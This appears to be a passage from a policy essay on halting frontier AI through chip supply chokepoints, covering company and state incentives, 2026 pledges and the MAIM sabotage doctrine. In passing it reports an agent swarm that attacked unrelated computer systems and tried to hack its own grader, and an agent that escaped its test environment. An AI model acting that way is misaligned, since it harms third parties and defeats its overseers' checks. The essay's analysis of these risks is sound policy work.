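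The Dutch government is already resisting its closest ally over the sales that ASML could lose under the MATCH Act. Nvidia's computing revenue in nine months of 2025 was $111 billion, about twelve times those sales, and a moratorium on new AI chips would end most of Nvidia's business. TSMC would keep its phone and laptop customers but lose the AI part of the high-performance computing business that brings in most of its revenue. Both companies' share prices also depend on expected growth, so investors would lose far more than a year's earnings.

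Other kinds of halt would cost these companies less. If governments capped training but let factories make replacement chips for running existing models, Nvidia and TSMC would keep some of their AI sales. A moratorium might benefit companies that own many chips, such as Google and Microsoft, because scarcity would raise the price they could charge to rent out those chips. These differences could affect which companies lobby against a halt, though all of them have invested heavily because they expect models to improve.

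Governments also have military reasons not to use the chokepoints to halt frontier AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) rejects a voluntary moratorium partly because armed forces want the same capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as hacking. It also argues that a treaty without a way to check compliance would be "toothless". Inspections could address much of the compliance problem if countries allowed them, but they would not reduce military demand for these capabilities.

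Even leaders who believe that AI is dangerous might continue developing it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". A leader who thinks that losing to a rival would be as bad as losing control of AI may accept a risk of more than 10% of losing control. For comparison, before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

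Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given a similar reason for not stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), he calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely. Amodei has a large financial stake in continuing. But many American officials also worry that China will build it first, and a halt that included China would address that worry better than one that did not.

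### How quickly beliefs can change

Advocates of a halt reply that governments' current incentives depend on what their leaders now believe about AI. If leaders came to think that a superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, including them, they would see no value in winning the race. On this view, the chokepoints matter because they would let governments act quickly once leaders changed their minds.

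The past few months offer some support. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that proposals to slow AI down had "made little sense" in 2023 but that he had recently become convinced a slowdown was needed. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that graded its work. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm might take over much of the internet.

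Sam Altman has moved in the same direction. In 2023 he cited hardware overhang as a reason to go fast. In late 2026 he was asking for limits on how far AI may surpass people. OpenAI also reported that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from its test environment.

One serious incident can change what the heads of AI companies are willing to propose, even if it does little damage. But neither Altman nor Amodei now supports a halt. Amodei says that pacing does not mean stopping training or technical progress. Both have moved only to racing more carefully, which is a much smaller step than closing TSMC's packaging lines.

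Governments also need time to turn new beliefs into action. Amodei observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that Congress can take several years to pass a law, and AI can change completely in that time. He describes chip export controls as one of several policies that keep future choices open. Advocates of a halt argue that registering chips now would do the same. A frightened government could order a factory to close within days, but it could not produce a reliable register of chips that quickly.

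Public opinion might also shift faster than official policy. But voters would probably accept a cap on training more readily than a chip moratorium, because the cap would threaten fewer jobs and pensions.

### Talks and promises in late 2026

Relations between Washington and Beijing have improved since China announced its October 2025 controls. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and plan to meet again at a G20 summit, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026). In September the two countries set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. After the November summit in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

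A hotline helps if something goes wrong, and officials who already talk about AI could negotiate a treaty sooner. But neither Washington nor Beijing has offered to limit training or admit inspectors. Washington is also tightening chip controls while it talks, and Amodei wants it to coordinate with China on safety while holding "the line on export controls". That may be sensible for a country that wants to slow down without losing its lead, but it also gives Beijing grounds to suspect that American safety proposals are meant to keep China behind.

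On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

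Amodei published his second essay a few hours earlier, outlining a law that would include a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. In the meantime, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help build better ones. It has also put off the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Anthropic has since answered OpenAI's proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). In it, Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to cooperate, but argued that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable.

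The 14-day wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the news. Investors evidently did not expect the wait to cost much, though share prices move for many reasons. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), who wants development to stop, compares the company to a driver who is going 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and has offered to slow to 85.

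OpenAI's pause in September is better evidence of willingness to give something up, because the company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it was one company's temporary decision. OpenAI now wants shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind, which is also the main argument for governments to enforce them.

In November, ten companies and six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which supports outside testing and shared warnings about serious incidents. It sets no common risk limits, and neither China nor the United States signed, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States is the most important of the six governments with direct authority over the main chip suppliers.

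Opposition to data centres may have more political force. According to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, candidates from both American parties blamed data centres for voters' electricity bills in their 2026 campaigns. A national ban on building data centres would slow the growth of American computing power without any foreign government's agreement. But AI companies could continue training models at existing sites, and Nvidia could sell its chips to countries that were still building. Voters who care mainly about their bills might also be satisfied if AI companies paid for their own power plants. These campaigns could help win votes for a halt, but they have not yet called for one.

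### Whether an unused power is evidence

A government can have a power it has never used. Taiwan has never closed TSMC's packaging lines, but there is little doubt that it could. The EUV case is stronger, because a government has enforced a restriction on the supply chain for years. Together, these cases are good evidence that a halt to chip production is technically possible.

They are much weaker evidence that leaders could bring about a halt if they tried. Whether leaders could do so depends on why they haven't already. If the only reason is that they don't believe AI is dangerous enough, a change of belief could be sufficient. But the people closest to the technology have already become more worried, and they still cite China and their competitors as reasons to continue. Each would have to trust the others to stop as well. Gwern's nuclear example is a warning, since the United States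 never used its monopoly on the bomb to stop the Soviet programme.

### Sabotage without an agreement

Hendrycks and colleagues, including former Google head Eric Schmidt, suggest that rival states might restrain one another without a treaty. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other would strike back. A state that saw a rival close to building a dominant AI would fear for its survival, whether or not the rival could control the AI, and would sabotage the project. States that expected sabotage would not start such a project.

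The attacks would escalate from spying to secretly corrupting training runs or making chips fail more often. If that did not work, a state could openly launch cyberattacks on power and cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think a large project could not protect itself, because building underground would take three to five times as long as building on the surface and would still leave it vulnerable to insiders and hackers.

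"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that states are already deterred from racing to superintelligence by the threat that rivals would sabotage their AI projects, and that this deterrence, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), could delay superintelligence. MAIM would also give states a reason to accept inspections, because a country that could show its data centres were doing harmless work would have less reason to fear sabotage. Unlike a halt based on chip factories, MAIM would not require Taiwan or the Netherlands to give up income.

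The blogger thezvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, doubts that threatening to attack a rival's AI project would deter anyone. For deterrence to work, each side would have to recognise that superintelligence was close, believe that its rival recognised it too, and expect the rival to risk war over it. Countries have often failed to act on clearer threats, and North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly judged that nobody would go far enough to stop it. The blogger also questions whether sabotage could delay a project by more than a few months, and whether missile attacks on data centres would stay limited.

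This criticism seems right about relying on MAIM to produce a lasting halt. Threatening sabotage is also a dangerous substitute for inspections, since a false alarm could start a war. But the possibility of sabotage weakens the claim that a halt needs every government's willing consent, because a country that refused to join might still hesitate to build a huge training site if two or three powerful rivals had credibly threatened to disable it.

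However, sabotage works only if the attacker can find the site. A site the size of New Carlisle is easy to find, but satellites would probably miss one with 1,000 chips. The threat of attack would give governments a reason to split their projects among small sites, and better algorithms and distributed training methods would make that easier each year.
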